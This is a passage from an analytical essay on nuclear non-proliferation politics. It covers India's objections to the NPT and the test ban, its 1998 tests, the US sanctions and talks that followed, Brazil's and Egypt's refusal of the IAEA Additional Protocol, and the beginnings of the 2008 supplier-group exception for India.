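Jaswant Singh, the prime minister's adviser, later called the 1995 extension the turning point. He wrote that India could have lived with an undeclared option "in a world where nuclear weapons had not been formally legitimized", but no longer after the extension. This overstates what changed. The treaty had recognised the five nuclear-weapon states since 1968, and the extension left their duty to negotiate disarmament in place. India lost only the hope that the non-nuclear members would let the treaty lapse, which they no longer had the power to do.

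### A test ban that needed India

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) forbids every member to carry out any nuclear explosion, so its text creates no privileged class. India had called for an end to testing in 1954, and in 1993 it still supported UN resolutions for a ban. Karp (1998), in *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence*, traces how India's position changed. In October 1995 Prime Minister Narasimha Rao said that India would support a ban only with a clear commitment to global disarmament. In January 1996 India's ambassador to the Geneva talks made a timetable for disarmament a condition of India's support.

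India also said that the ban would work unequally. The five nuclear powers had carried out more than 2,000 tests, and could use the data to keep improving their weapons through computer simulation and "sub-critical" experiments, which stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. A country that had tested only once could not do this. The objection has substance, since a ban that applies equally to everyone can still favour countries that have already done their testing.

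India blocked the text of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Geneva in August 1996. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it that September by 158 votes to three, with only Bhutan and Libya joining India in voting against it. India took particular offence at a clause that allowed the treaty to enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, had ratified it.

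Singh called this clause coercive and blamed China for it, though Britain and Russia had also pressed for it. He argued that it broke the rule that a treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined. This legal objection is weak, because the clause places no duty on India and in effect gives it a veto. His political objection is stronger, because if the treaty is not in force after three years, the states that have ratified it may meet to consider how to bring it into force sooner, and India expected to be the target of any such effort.

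Not everyone in New Delhi thought the ban would hurt India. In *The Pralay Mythology*, Kanti Bajpai, an Indian scholar of international security, told the novelist Amitav Ghosh that India had a design it had tested in 1974 and Pakistan had none, so a ban would have preserved India's lead and stopped China from testing. This argument is incomplete, because China is believed to have given Pakistan a bomb design that, according to Kampani, China had apparently proved in a 1966 test. China had also finished its own testing by the time the treaty opened for signature.

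Bajpai suspected that the government had never meant to sign. He recalled a foreign secretary assuring people that no treaty would emerge for at least a decade, and in retrospect he thought officials had wanted to keep the option of testing. In late 1995 the United States detected preparations at Pokhran, the site in Rajasthan where India had exploded its 1974 device. Rao held back, and Karp thinks Rao's own doubts mattered more than American pressure. India's objection to the treaty was fair, but India also raised it to keep the option of testing. Its position had been similar in 1968, when officials privately recommended arguing for disarmament to justify a refusal they had already decided on.

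### Five tests in May

The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, took office in March 1998 at the head of a coalition of 13 parties. The BJP's manifesto had promised to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons" but had not mentioned tests. On 11 May, three years to the day after the NPT's extension, India set off three devices at Pokhran, and it set off two more on 13 May. According to *Evolution of India's Nuclear Policy*, a paper the Indian government gave to parliament, the first three were a fission device, a thermonuclear device (a hydrogen bomb) and one with a yield below a thousand tonnes of TNT. The two on 13 May also had yields below a thousand tonnes.

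Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee asked the lower house to thank the scientists for "a renewed sense of national pride and self-confidence" (Vajpayee 1998, *Recent Nuclear Tests in Pokhran*). Pakistan conducted its own tests the next day. The Acronym Institute's *South Asia Nuclear Crisis* (1998) reproduces the Indian foreign ministry's reaction that Pakistan's explosions vindicated "our assessment and our policy". Another reading is that India's tests had given Pakistan the occasion to test.

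### Singh's two arguments

Singh's article *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, which appeared that autumn, combines an argument about equality with an argument about danger. The argument about equality runs as follows:

1. Every nation's security interests are equal and legitimate.
2. The five nuclear powers keep their weapons because they believe deterrence protects them, and most other countries shelter under one of their arsenals.
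3. If deterrence works for the West, nobody has explained why it would not work for India.
4. The 1995 extension made the division between haves and have-nots permanent, so India cannot expect disarmament to remove it.
5. The world must therefore either disarm completely or accept equal security for everyone, which for India means its own deterrent.

Singh exaggerates in his second step, where he concludes that only Africa and southern Asia lay outside nuclear protection. He counted all of Latin America as protected because its states belong to the Organization of American States, but that body gives no nuclear guarantee, and the Latin American states had made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. He also counted the former Soviet bloc because of a NATO partnership scheme that contained no promise of defence.

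A larger problem is that the argument applies equally to other countries. Indonesia's and Egypt's security interests are as legitimate as India's, and Singh gave no reason in this part of the article why India should be entitled to the bomb and they should not. He could reply that India prefers the other solution, universal disarmament, but the section describing India's new position is headed "Join the Club".

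The argument about danger needs none of this:

1. China defeated India in a border war in 1962 and has had nuclear weapons since 1964.
2. China has helped Pakistan to build nuclear weapons and missiles, in violation of the NPT.
3. The United States has been unwilling or unable to stop this, and nobody guarantees India's security.
4. India must therefore deter both neighbours itself.

This argument would stand even if the NPT had never created two classes of state, and a firm guarantee or a change in Chinese behaviour could in principle have answered it. Few other countries could make it, because few sit between two nuclear-armed rivals. Its complaint about the rules is that they allowed selective exceptions, since China broke its promises without penalty while India, which Singh says violated no agreement, could not buy reactor parts. Kampani reports that the Indian strategists who lobbied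 for tests emphasised this contrast, since Washington was offering China access to technology as an incentive to behave.

In his letter to President Clinton explaining the tests, Vajpayee used only the second argument, citing the border dispute with China and China's help to Pakistan. For the Indian critic in Himal's *Doomsday clock*, this exposed the talk of fighting apartheid as a pretext. The critic called the real reasons "crass, regional and demeaning" and read the letter as an invitation to Washington to join India against China. The critic also noted that India's own doctrine had until then called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". The letter is good evidence of what Vajpayee thought would persuade an American president. It is weaker evidence of his motive, since it would have been odd to complain about a privileged nuclear club to its leading member.

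### Why 1998?

The inequality that Singh described was thirty years old when India tested, so it cannot by itself explain the timing. Any account of the tests also has to explain why India did not test on earlier occasions when it came close. A former Indian president confirmed that the government had planned a test for 1983. Rao's engineers were ready to test in the winter of 1995. In May 1996 the BJP won power for the first time and ordered tests at once, but the scientists needed 30 days and the government lasted only 13.

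Most of the evidence suggests that India's neighbourhood was becoming safer shortly before the tests, which weakens the argument that a growing threat caused them. India and China had agreed in 1993 and 1996 to keep their border peaceful, and the Indian army had withdrawn some of its mountain divisions. China had dropped the one missile programme that Karp says was aimed specifically at India. The two prime ministers who preceded Vajpayee both said they saw no threat to national security when they left office.

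The order of 1996 shows that the BJP wanted to test two years before Pakistan launched a new missile, the Ghauri, on 6 April 1998. This is stronger evidence about the launch's role than the date of the government's decision, which is disputed. A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, who ran India's defence research organisation, said that the government made the final decision 30 days before the first test, which would be just after the launch and makes the launch look like a trigger. Karp doubts that the launch was decisive and thinks that ministers had probably approved the tests within days of the March election.

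The strongest version of the threat explanation rests on doubt about India's weapons rather than on a sudden danger. India had untested weapons, and a government that relied on them might reasonably want to know that they worked. But that would have justified a test at any time in the 1990s, so it does not explain why Vajpayee was unwilling to accept the doubt that Rao, Deve Gowda and Gujral had accepted.

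Kampani attributes the tests to domestic politics. The BJP and its forerunners had wanted the bomb since 1951, long before China had one. By 1998 the party was about 70 seats short of a majority, and its allies would not accept its most divisive religious policies, such as building a Hindu temple on the site of a demolished mosque at Ayodhya. The bomb was a nationalist cause that the allies could support. Polls in India's four largest cities found more than 90 per cent approval. This explanation fits both 1996 and 1998, the only two times the BJP had been able to order tests.

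Singh replied that a party chasing votes would have needed only one simple explosion, whereas India tested a range of devices. That is evidence against elections as the only motive, but India's scientists would have wanted just such a range. Their civilian programme was failing, and had received only about six billion of the 140 billion rupees it requested for 1992–97. Engineers who had designed new warheads were nearing retirement without having seen them tested. Perkovich also lists the ambition and persuasiveness of leading scientists among the causes of proliferation in India, France and Britain. Scientists had been pressing for tests since the early 1980s, however, so their lobbying explains why everything was ready but does little to explain the date.

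Karp puts more weight on missiles. India had tested the Agni three times by 1994. The missile had a range of about 2,500 km and was intended only for nuclear warheads. Rao then declared the programme complete, but the next government revived it under pressure from parliament and the defence scientists, and by November 1997 had committed itself to production. Karp thinks this made nuclear tests "virtually inevitable" and that a government other than the BJP's might well have carried them out sooner or later.

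The prestige motive is harder to date, though there is plenty of evidence for it. Perkovich quotes a BJP spokesman who complained in 1993 that Indians faced racial contempt and promised that nuclear weapons would bring "prestige, power, standing". Kampani found that after the tests Indian diplomats worked mainly to win recognition as a nuclear power. They gave lower priority to talks with China and Pakistan about preventing a war, though a government worried about attack might have put those talks first.

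Bajpai told Ghosh a story that combines the equality and security arguments. In a debate at the National Defence College, around the time of the test-ban talks, he went through the ways India and China might end up fighting and argued that nuclear weapons would help in none of them. Someone asked K. Subrahmanyam, the best-known advocate of an Indian bomb, to reply. By Bajpai's account, Subrahmanyam said this was more or less right, but that India needed the weapons so that a border settlement with China would look like one "freely arrived at between equals". Bajpai was Subrahmanyam's opponent in the debate, and his is the only account of the exchange. If it is accurate, unequal status did motivate at least one influential Indian, though he was troubled more by India's standing next to China, and how it looked to the Indian public, than by the wording of the NPT.

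The treaty decisions of 1995 and 1996 affected the timing of the tests, though not by creating any new inequality. Kampani writes that after the extension and the test ban, Indian strategists came to fear that a worldwide norm was hardening and that they would soon lose the chance to test for good. He accepts that this was a reasonable reading. That fear explains the cluster of activity from late 1995 to 1998, after twelve quiet years, and the BJP's arrival in office explains why the tests came in the month they did. The charge of apartheid described the old inequality, but India felt pressure to act because that inequality seemed about to become irreversible.

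### The language of race

India was comparing the NPT to apartheid by the late 1960s, but in 1998 the government used the comparison to justify a bomb. In a newspaper article that August, Singh (1998) wrote that India could not accept "a semicolonial and inferior status" in which others decided what its security required.

In her 2001 article *"Nuclear Apartheid" as Political Position*, the political scientist Shampa Biswas examines this language and asks whether race had become "a postcolonial resource". She takes the accusation seriously because rich, mostly white countries had the largest say in who could be trusted with the bomb, and much Western alarm about Indian and Pakistani weapons assumed that people there were less rational. But she also considers how the charge was used within India. Speaking of apartheid presented all Indians as one people suffering the same injury, which suited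 a party trying to define the nation as Hindu and hid the exclusion of Muslims and others at home.

Events in the weeks after the tests gave her argument some support. A Hindu organisation allied to the BJP proposed building a temple at the test site, and there was a plan to carry radioactive sand around Rajasthan. The government had code-named the tests Shakti, a Hindu term for divine energy.

The racial reading also fits Singh's own case poorly. The nuclear power he accused most often was China, an Asian country that had itself suffered under European empires. He also worried about Pakistan's bomb, and Pakistan had as much reason as India to resent the colonial past.

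Chacko, who has studied India's disarmament diplomacy, rejects the idea that it was only a cover. In her account, the struggle against British rule left Indian nationalists with both a critique of Western modernity and the belief that India had fallen under British rule because it had failed to become modern. A politician who held both views could sincerely denounce a world order based on nuclear weapons and also want India to have them. This explains better than plain hypocrisy does why India proposed abolishing nuclear weapons and ordered its own in the same year. It does little to explain the BJP, whose leaders had openly scorned the older moral tone. Singh described India as moving from the "moralistic" to the "realistic".

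### The Security Council and the sanctions

On 6 June 1998 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests by India and Pakistan and demanded that they carry out no more. The Council called on both countries to stop making nuclear weapons, missiles to carry them, and plutonium or enriched uranium for bombs, and urged them to join the NPT and the test ban treaty "without delay and without conditions". It also recalled that neither could have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. It imposed no sanctions.

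The resolution seemed to illustrate India's complaint, since the Council's five permanent members are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. But the other ten members also voted for it, including Brazil, which had objected to the NPT as long as India had and was about to join the treaty. Japan and Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, were among the resolution's sponsors.

American sanctions were automatic. If any state other than the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers exploded a nuclear device, a 1994 law required the president to end most aid, military sales and government credit to it, and to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The United States also listed Indian organisations to which American firms could not sell certain goods, or in some cases anything.

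Karp predicted in 1998 that the sanctions would achieve little because India's economy was too large, other countries would go on supplying it, and voters supported the policy. American interests weakened the sanctions even faster than he implied. In July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits, in time for American growers to bid for a Pakistani wheat order. In the autumn it let the president waive other measures, and Clinton soon did. President Bush lifted the remaining test sanctions on both countries on 22 September 2001, although neither had met the Security Council's demands. He needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban after the attacks of 11 September.

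### What Washington asked for

While the sanctions were in force, Singh was negotiating with Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state. They met fourteen times in seven countries over two and a half years. Talbott (1998), in *Letter, Strobe Talbott to Jaswant Singh (Draft)*, set out the American position that August in four requests:

| Request | India's position by the end of the talks |
|---|---|
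| Promise to sign and ratify the test ban by September 1999 | Kept up a voluntary halt to testing, but did not sign |
| Stop producing plutonium and uranium for weapons while governments negotiated a treaty to ban it | Would negotiate, but would not stop producing |
| Make do with two types of nuclear-capable missile, and store warheads and missiles apart | Accepted no outside limit; an official board drafted a doctrine with nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air |
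| Adopt the supplier groups' guidelines and control lists, and stop opposing the groups | Tightened its export controls, but stayed outside the groups |

Joining the NPT was not among them. Talbott told Singh that many people in Congress and in arms-control organisations wanted India to join at once and give up its weapons, and that this remained a long-term American goal. The two men had agreed to leave it aside for the near term. Within two months of voting for Resolution 1172, the United States was bargaining over the size and readiness of an Indian arsenal whose existence it officially opposed.

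The fourth request dealt with India's campaign against the supplier groups. Talbott wrote that it was "especially important" for India to stop trying to "de-legitimize" them, because in doing so it had made common cause with states that had ulterior motives. Washington evidently thought the charge of discrimination did enough damage to be worth bargaining over. Talbott treated it as a position India could trade away and did not address whether it was true.

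In October 1999, a month after the deadline Talbott had proposed, the US Senate voted against ratifying the test ban. The vote made it hard for American diplomats to press India to accept a treaty that their own legislature had rejected.

Talbott described the talks in a later memoir, whose first chapter is *The Lost Half Century* (Brookings, 2004). The United States had offered to limit the bomb's harm to relations if India limited its arsenal. India, he wrote, had intended from the start to wait until the Americans tired of objecting, and Singh "came closer to achieving his objective" than he did. Talbott was admitting that Singh had done better, which makes his account more credible than a boast would be. He had reason to soften the admission by stressing what else the talks achieved, and he did, writing that in 1999 India trusted Clinton enough to let him help end a conflict with Pakistan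 that could have become nuclear, and that Clinton paid a triumphant visit to India in March 2000.

India had argued its case to Talbott on grounds of sovereignty, security and equity. He understood why it resented China's place among the five nuclear-weapon states, and he called the NPT's disarmament promise "a sop to the 'have-nots'", which is close to what India had been saying since 1968. He conceded none of this in the negotiations. The United States never accepted that the treaty's two classes were unjust, and it did not propose to recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state under it. But it gradually stopped penalising India for staying outside the treaty, and in 2008 it persuaded the nuclear suppliers to do the same.

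## Why Brazil and Egypt refuse the IAEA Additional Protocol

India, which also objected to inspections, never joined the NPT. Brazil and Egypt did, and the IAEA inspects all the nuclear material they declare. Since 1997 it has also asked members to accept an Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for material and plants that a government has not declared. Both countries refuse, arguing that they bear a heavier burden than other states, namely the five nuclear-weapon states in Brazil's case and Israel in Egypt's.

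### What Iraq hid from inspectors

In the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, to check the fuel for its research reactors. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. The inspectors did not discover this until after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, but on routine visits inspectors could go only to agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. The course notes *International Safeguards* describe this limit as standard.

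The IAEA could already request a "special inspection" somewhere else, but it needed grounds for suspicion, and the state could refuse. North Korea refused such a request in 1993 and announced that it was leaving the NPT. The agency could strengthen some methods under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, according to an IAEA overview. The agency's board approved a model text for the Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540, in May 1997.

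The Protocol requires a state to describe much more than its nuclear material. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists fuel-cycle research, nuclear waste and trade in trigger-list items among the additions. The state must also describe every building on a nuclear site and report any workshop that makes centrifuge parts.

Inspectors can then ask for "complementary access" to check that the declarations are complete, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also ask to take environmental samples at places the state never declared. An inspector wipes a cotton cloth over a surface, and a laboratory looks for microscopic uranium particles and measures their enrichment. Enrichment plants release these particles, which are hard to remove completely, so inspectors can detect enrichment work even after it has stopped.

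| | Comprehensive safeguards only | With the Additional Protocol | Nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | All its nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also research, equipment makers, mines and listed exports | What it offers |
| Where inspectors go | Mainly agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings on nuclear sites and, for sampling, undeclared places | Plants the IAEA selects from the state's list |
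| Best finding the IAEA can reach | Declared material remained in peaceful use | All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | Material in selected plants remained in peaceful use or was properly withdrawn |

### Who accepts the Protocol

Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* if it joins, while the nuclear-weapon states choose which measures to accept. The U.S. Code preserves the American government's right to limit complementary access, and it bars inspectors from seeing pricing, patent and research data unless the Protocol requires access.

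The nuclear powers accept less under the Protocol because it is meant to find secret weapons work in countries that have promised not to do any. The United States has made no such promise, but its declaration is still useful because a list of American exports can help inspectors find an undeclared plant elsewhere. The burden is still unequal, and the nuclear powers may even withdraw material from safeguards, as the IAEA acknowledges in its findings for 2024.

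By June 2026, 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and a Protocol in force, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna (2026). The five nuclear-weapon states and India, which has a narrower version, bring the total to 146. Brazil and Egypt are not among the signatories listed in the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), and neither is Argentina. Since then, only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia have brought Protocols into force.

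Japan's mission told the IAEA's board that, without a Protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. For 31 states without one in 2024, the IAEA concluded only that their declared material was in peaceful use. That finding is not an accusation, and many countries that have accepted the Protocol receive it while the IAEA evaluates them. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency had reached its "broader conclusion" that all material was in peaceful use for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. The IAEA first reached the broader conclusion for Morocco in 2024, 13 years after the country's Protocol took effect.

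### The screens at Resende

Brazil's first serious quarrel with the IAEA over enrichment was about inspectors' access to its centrifuges, not the Protocol. In 2004 Brazil was preparing to open a plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, using centrifuges its navy had developed. It had put screens around the machines and would not let inspectors look behind them. Brazil said its design was better than American and French technology and that visitors could copy it. The secret was probably a magnetic bearing that supported the spinning rotor.

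Inspectors can check much of an enrichment plant's work without seeing a centrifuge, by measuring the uranium that enters and leaves. For example, 1,000 kg of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. If Resende turns it into 111 kg of fuel enriched to 4% and 889 kg of waste at 0.3%, the fuel contains 4.4 kg of uranium-235 and the waste 2.7 kg, so the accounts balance. If the operator diverts some of the fuel, the accounts no longer balance.

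But the accounts would still balance if the operator fed in undeclared uranium through an extra pipe and drew off the product through another. Inspectors are more likely to notice these pipes if they can see the machines and their connections, so the IAEA had a good technical reason to object. Brazilian officials replied that their country was not part of any "axis of evil", President George W. Bush's phrase for Iran, Iraq and North Korea, and that the pressure for access looked like an attempt to steal industrial secrets.

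Late in 2004 Brazil and the IAEA agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden and inspectors would measure the gas entering and leaving them. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had said he was sure Brazil had no plans for nuclear weapons. The plant opened in May 2006. Iran was under heavy pressure over its own enrichment programme at the time, so critics could call the settlement a selective exception. The cases differed, because Iran had hidden its enrichment work from the IAEA for years, while Brazil had opened its material to inspection in 1994. It is less clear whether the IAEA would have accepted as little from a country that the United States distrusted.

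### Brazil's condition

Brazil's *National Strategy of Defense*, which President Lula approved by decree on 18 December 2008, made the refusal formal policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) quotes the passage in which Brazil declines any additions to the NPT that broaden the treaty's restrictions while the nuclear powers have made no progress on "the central premise of the Treaty", their own disarmament. NTI reads this as a refusal of the Additional Protocol and connects it with the navy's enrichment work, which the Protocol would open to closer inspection.

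At the NPT members' 2015 conference, the Brazilian government (2015) again argued that any new commitment, including stronger verification, must be judged against the nuclear-weapon states' record on disarmament. In the same report, it explained that Brazil had joined the treaty in 1998 partly because the 1995 conference had strengthened the review process. On this view, Brazil accepted the treaty's unequal terms as they then stood but did not agree to greater inequality. A Brazilian government defence policy paper lists reversing the NPT's "asymmetries" as a national goal.

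This is a fair reading of the bargain, and it holds even if disarmament isn't a legal condition of the treaty, since the Protocol is a new agreement that Brazil is free to refuse. But this reading doesn't answer defenders of the Protocol, who say the Protocol only adds ways to check the declaration of all nuclear material that Brazil already owes the IAEA, without requiring Brazil to renounce anything more. Brazil can reply that describing research that uses no nuclear material and opening more buildings to inspectors are new duties, whatever their purpose.

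The condition is also vague. Global nuclear arsenals had shrunk by more than half between the mid-1980s and 2008, so a literal reader could say the nuclear powers had already made some progress. Brazil evidently wanted more, but it has not said how much would be enough. A government using the Protocol as a bargaining chip would normally specify what it wanted in return.

Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason. The Protocol allows "managed access", under which a state can cover equipment or restrict inspectors' routes to protect proprietary information, as Brazil already does at Resende. Japan, Germany and the Netherlands run centrifuge plants with the Protocol in force and still keep trade secrets. Brazil may fear that managed access leaves too much to negotiation with inspectors, but those three countries' experience suggests that the risk is manageable.

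### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's navy has wanted a nuclear-powered submarine since the 1970s. France agreed in 2008 to help with the hull, and Brazil is developing the reactor and its fuel itself. The NPT does not prohibit naval reactors, but the submarine would make Brazil's nuclear material harder to account for. Inspectors cannot check fuel in a submarine on patrol, and the navy does not want them to learn how the reactor works.

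The standard safeguards agreement lets a state take naval fuel out of safeguards while it is in use, and *International Safeguards* notes that no country has ever done so. Brazil's four-party agreement with Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA instead provides for "special procedures" for the fuel but does not define them. The procedures must show how much uranium goes into the reactor and that the same amount comes back, without revealing the reactor's design. Brazil opened talks on them with the IAEA after notifying it in December 2021. In June 2026 the European Union noted that the agency was still consulting states that plan naval reactors.

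The Protocol matters more here than at Resende. If Brazil removes some enriched uranium from normal inspection, other countries will want more assurance that it has no uranium hidden elsewhere, which the Protocol is designed to provide. Brazil is reluctant because the navy makes the fuel at Iperó, beside the workshops and the prototype reactor. Under the Protocol, Brazil would have to describe those buildings, and inspectors could ask to enter them.

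Australia shows that a country can accept the Protocol and still pursue naval reactors. It was the first state to bring a Protocol into force, in December 1997, and plans to operate nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. But it will receive sealed reactors and will not enrich uranium or make the reactor fuel, so it has much less to show inspectors than Brazil does. Brazilians who see a double standard can point out that Australia's reactors will run on weapons-grade uranium, while Brazil plans to use low-enriched fuel.

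### The supplier group's exception for a regional arrangement

In February 2004 President Bush proposed that suppliers sell nuclear equipment only to states that had accepted the Additional Protocol. He also wanted them to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries that did not already have working enrichment and reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Suppliers Group never made the Protocol a condition of all sales, but it spent seven years discussing whether to require it for sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

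The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil, members since the 1990s, refused to accept the Protocol as a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology. The group's guidelines of June 2011 require a buyer of this technology to belong to the NPT, comply with its safeguards agreement, and have the Protocol in force. Until the Protocol is in force, however, a buyer may qualify through safeguards agreements that include a regional accounting and control arrangement approved by the IAEA's board.

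The rule names no country, but it was written for ABACC. European Union members also belong to a regional inspection system, Euratom, but they have adopted the Protocol. The phrase "pending this" suggests that Argentina and Brazil will eventually adopt it too, but the guidelines set no deadline. In practice, refusing the Protocol does not count against either country when it seeks to import enrichment technology.

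ABACC is not a technical substitute for the Protocol, because it inspects only declared plants and cannot verify that Brazil and Argentina are hiding nothing. Supporters of the exception can answer that the two neighbours also watch each other. That makes a secret programme less likely, but this is a political judgment about South America, and the IAEA cannot base a finding on it.

Brazil got this concession because it had a vote in the group. India, which was outside the group, had complained about the suppliers' rules for decades, but the group still adopted its full-scope safeguards requirement in 1992. Egypt was also outside and could not bargain over the 2011 text.

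### Egypt and Israel's position outside the treaty

Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. It had hoped that Israel would join too, but Israel never has. The IAEA applies safeguards in Israel only to particular items, which do not include the Dimona reactor, believed to have produced the plutonium for Israel's weapons. But Egypt has to declare all its nuclear material. Egyptian officials have said repeatedly that they will not accept the Protocol while Israel's nuclear plants remain outside inspection.

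Egypt bases its case partly on a promise made at the NPT's 1995 conference. To win Arab agreement to the treaty's indefinite extension without a vote, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a zone free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The resolution also urged every state in the region to join the NPT and accept full safeguards. Israel attended only as an observer and did not consider itself bound. The European Union still says it fully supports the zone, but states have not agreed on how to establish it.

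In 2010 the NPT's members agreed to hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but the United States announced that it would not take place that year. On 29 April 2013 Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in Geneva for the next NPT review. The walkout publicised Egypt's complaint but did not bring Israel any closer to inspection. Egypt stayed in the treaty and kept its existing safeguards agreement.

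Refusing the Protocol has not stopped Egypt from buying reactors. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, is building four reactors of about 1,200 megawatts each at El Dabaa on the Mediterranean coast. Construction of the first began in July 2022. A Russian loan covers most of the cost, and Russia will also supply the fuel. The supplier group's rules do not require Egypt to have the Protocol for these exports, only comprehensive safeguards, which it has had since 1982.

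The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, signed the Protocol in 2009 and gave up enrichment and reprocessing as part of a nuclear agreement with the United States, then bought its reactors from South Korea. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the country has received the IAEA's broader conclusion for a fourth year. The Emirates gained a better reputation and access to American technology, but Egypt got reactors without signing the Protocol.

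### Grievance, bargaining or keeping options open

Many developing countries with the same complaints about the treaty have accepted the Protocol, so a state can object to unequal burdens and still accept further inspections. Indonesia, which had opposed the treaty's indefinite extension, signed the Protocol and brought it into force on the same day in September 1999. South Africa did the same in 2002. According to Hiroshima for Peace, South Africa supports universal adoption but wants the Protocol to remain voluntary. Mexico, another long-standing critic of the nuclear powers, brought its Protocol into force in 2011.

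The number of states that have adopted the Protocol is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them have little to inspect. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 86 states with a revised simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. The Protocol places a much smaller burden on Fiji than it would on Brazil. South Africa is a better comparison because it had enriched uranium and built bombs. But by 2002 it had dismantled them and had a strong interest in proving it, and unlike Brazil, it was not developing a naval reactor.

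Brazil's complaint about unequal burden appears sincere. It made the same complaint in the 1960s, when it had no centrifuges to protect, and it has never accepted that the treaty's inequality is permanent. Brazil refuses the Protocol when South Africa and Mexico do not because its naval programme gives the armed forces a practical reason to limit inspectors' access. The complaint alone does not explain the difference. There is no good evidence that Brazil is keeping open the option of a bomb. Its constitution forbids one, and it accepts inspectors from two agencies at its declared plants. Its enrichment skills would help a future government build a bomb sooner if it decided to, but the same is true of Japan, which has the Protocol.

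Egypt's refusal looks more like bargaining, since Egypt has said which country it wants to influence and what it wants that country to do. Egypt has also stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, again citing Israel. But the refusal gives Egypt little leverage, because Israel loses nothing if inspectors know less about Egypt. It mainly puts pressure on Western governments that want the Protocol to become universal, and they have been unwilling or unable to change Israel's policy to achieve that.

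Keeping the option of building nuclear weapons is a more plausible motive for Egypt than for Brazil, because Egypt has a nuclear-armed neighbour. In 2005 the IAEA reported that Egyptian scientists had carried out small undeclared nuclear experiments, though it found no sign of a weapons programme. Egypt also has no enrichment plant, and its reactors will run on Russian fuel. The Protocol would help settle the remaining doubts.

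Other Arab governments share Egypt's grievance against Israel, but by June 2026, 11 of the Arab League's 22 members had brought the Protocol into force, among them Jordan, Kuwait, Iraq and Morocco. Some had special reasons. Libya had just given up a secret weapons programme, and Iraq was trying to end the restrictions left over from its own. Jordan had no such history and borders Israel, yet it signed in July 1998, and its Protocol took effect the same day.

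## The 2008 exception for India and the dispute over criteria and country lists

Brazil and Egypt qualified to buy foreign reactors by renouncing nuclear weapons and opening all their declared nuclear material to inspection. In September 2008 India gained much the same access while keeping its weapons and opening only the plants it chose to classify as civilian. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which exporters had formed in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, granted this access by waiving its main rule for India alone.

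The deal began with the *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2005), issued in Washington on 18 July 2005. In it, Bush called India "a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology" and promised to seek changes to American law and international rules so that India could trade. The phrase avoided the NPT's term "nuclear-weapon State", which India cannot claim. Farooq wrote in *Joining the Club*, an article in a Pakistani magazine, that the statement gave India "virtual nuclear weapons status".

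In return, Manmohan Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, accept inspection of the civilian plants, and follow the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. He also promised to continue India's voluntary halt to nuclear testing and help negotiate a treaty against producing plutonium and uranium for bombs. Washington had by then dropped Talbott's 1998 requests that India ratify the test ban and stop producing bomb material while that treaty was being negotiated.

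### India decides what is civilian

In *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan* (2006), the Indian government said it would open 14 of its 22 ordinary power reactors, running or under construction, to inspectors by 2014. This would raise the inspected share of its generating capacity from 19% to 65%. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American legislators, counted only eight of the 14 as additions. India kept two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it consumes, out of inspection.

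The choice of which facilities to list as civilian was "solely an Indian determination", in the plan's words. India excluded any plant in a larger military complex, even if the plant did no military work. One of the nine research institutions on the civilian list was the Tata Memorial Centre, a cancer hospital, and the government acknowledged that all nine were "safeguards-irrelevant". India also agreed to shut CIRUS, the reactor that had made the plutonium for its 1974 test, but kept the larger Dhruva reactor uninspected.

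These terms put India between the NPT's two tiers. India chose which plants to open to inspection, as the five nuclear powers do, but accepted inspection of those plants "in perpetuity". After its experience at Tarapur, it wanted guaranteed fuel supplies in exchange. The United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve and, if deliveries stopped, to call together friendly suppliers such as Russia and France to restore them. India also reserved the right to take "corrective measures", which it did not specify, if foreign fuel ran out.

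### Three days in Vienna

Congress passed a law in December 2006 that opened the way for American nuclear trade with India, and the IAEA's board approved an inspection agreement with the country on 1 August 2008. The waiver still needed the consent of all 45 governments then in the NSG. A first meeting in August ended without agreement, and the group met again in Vienna on 4 September.

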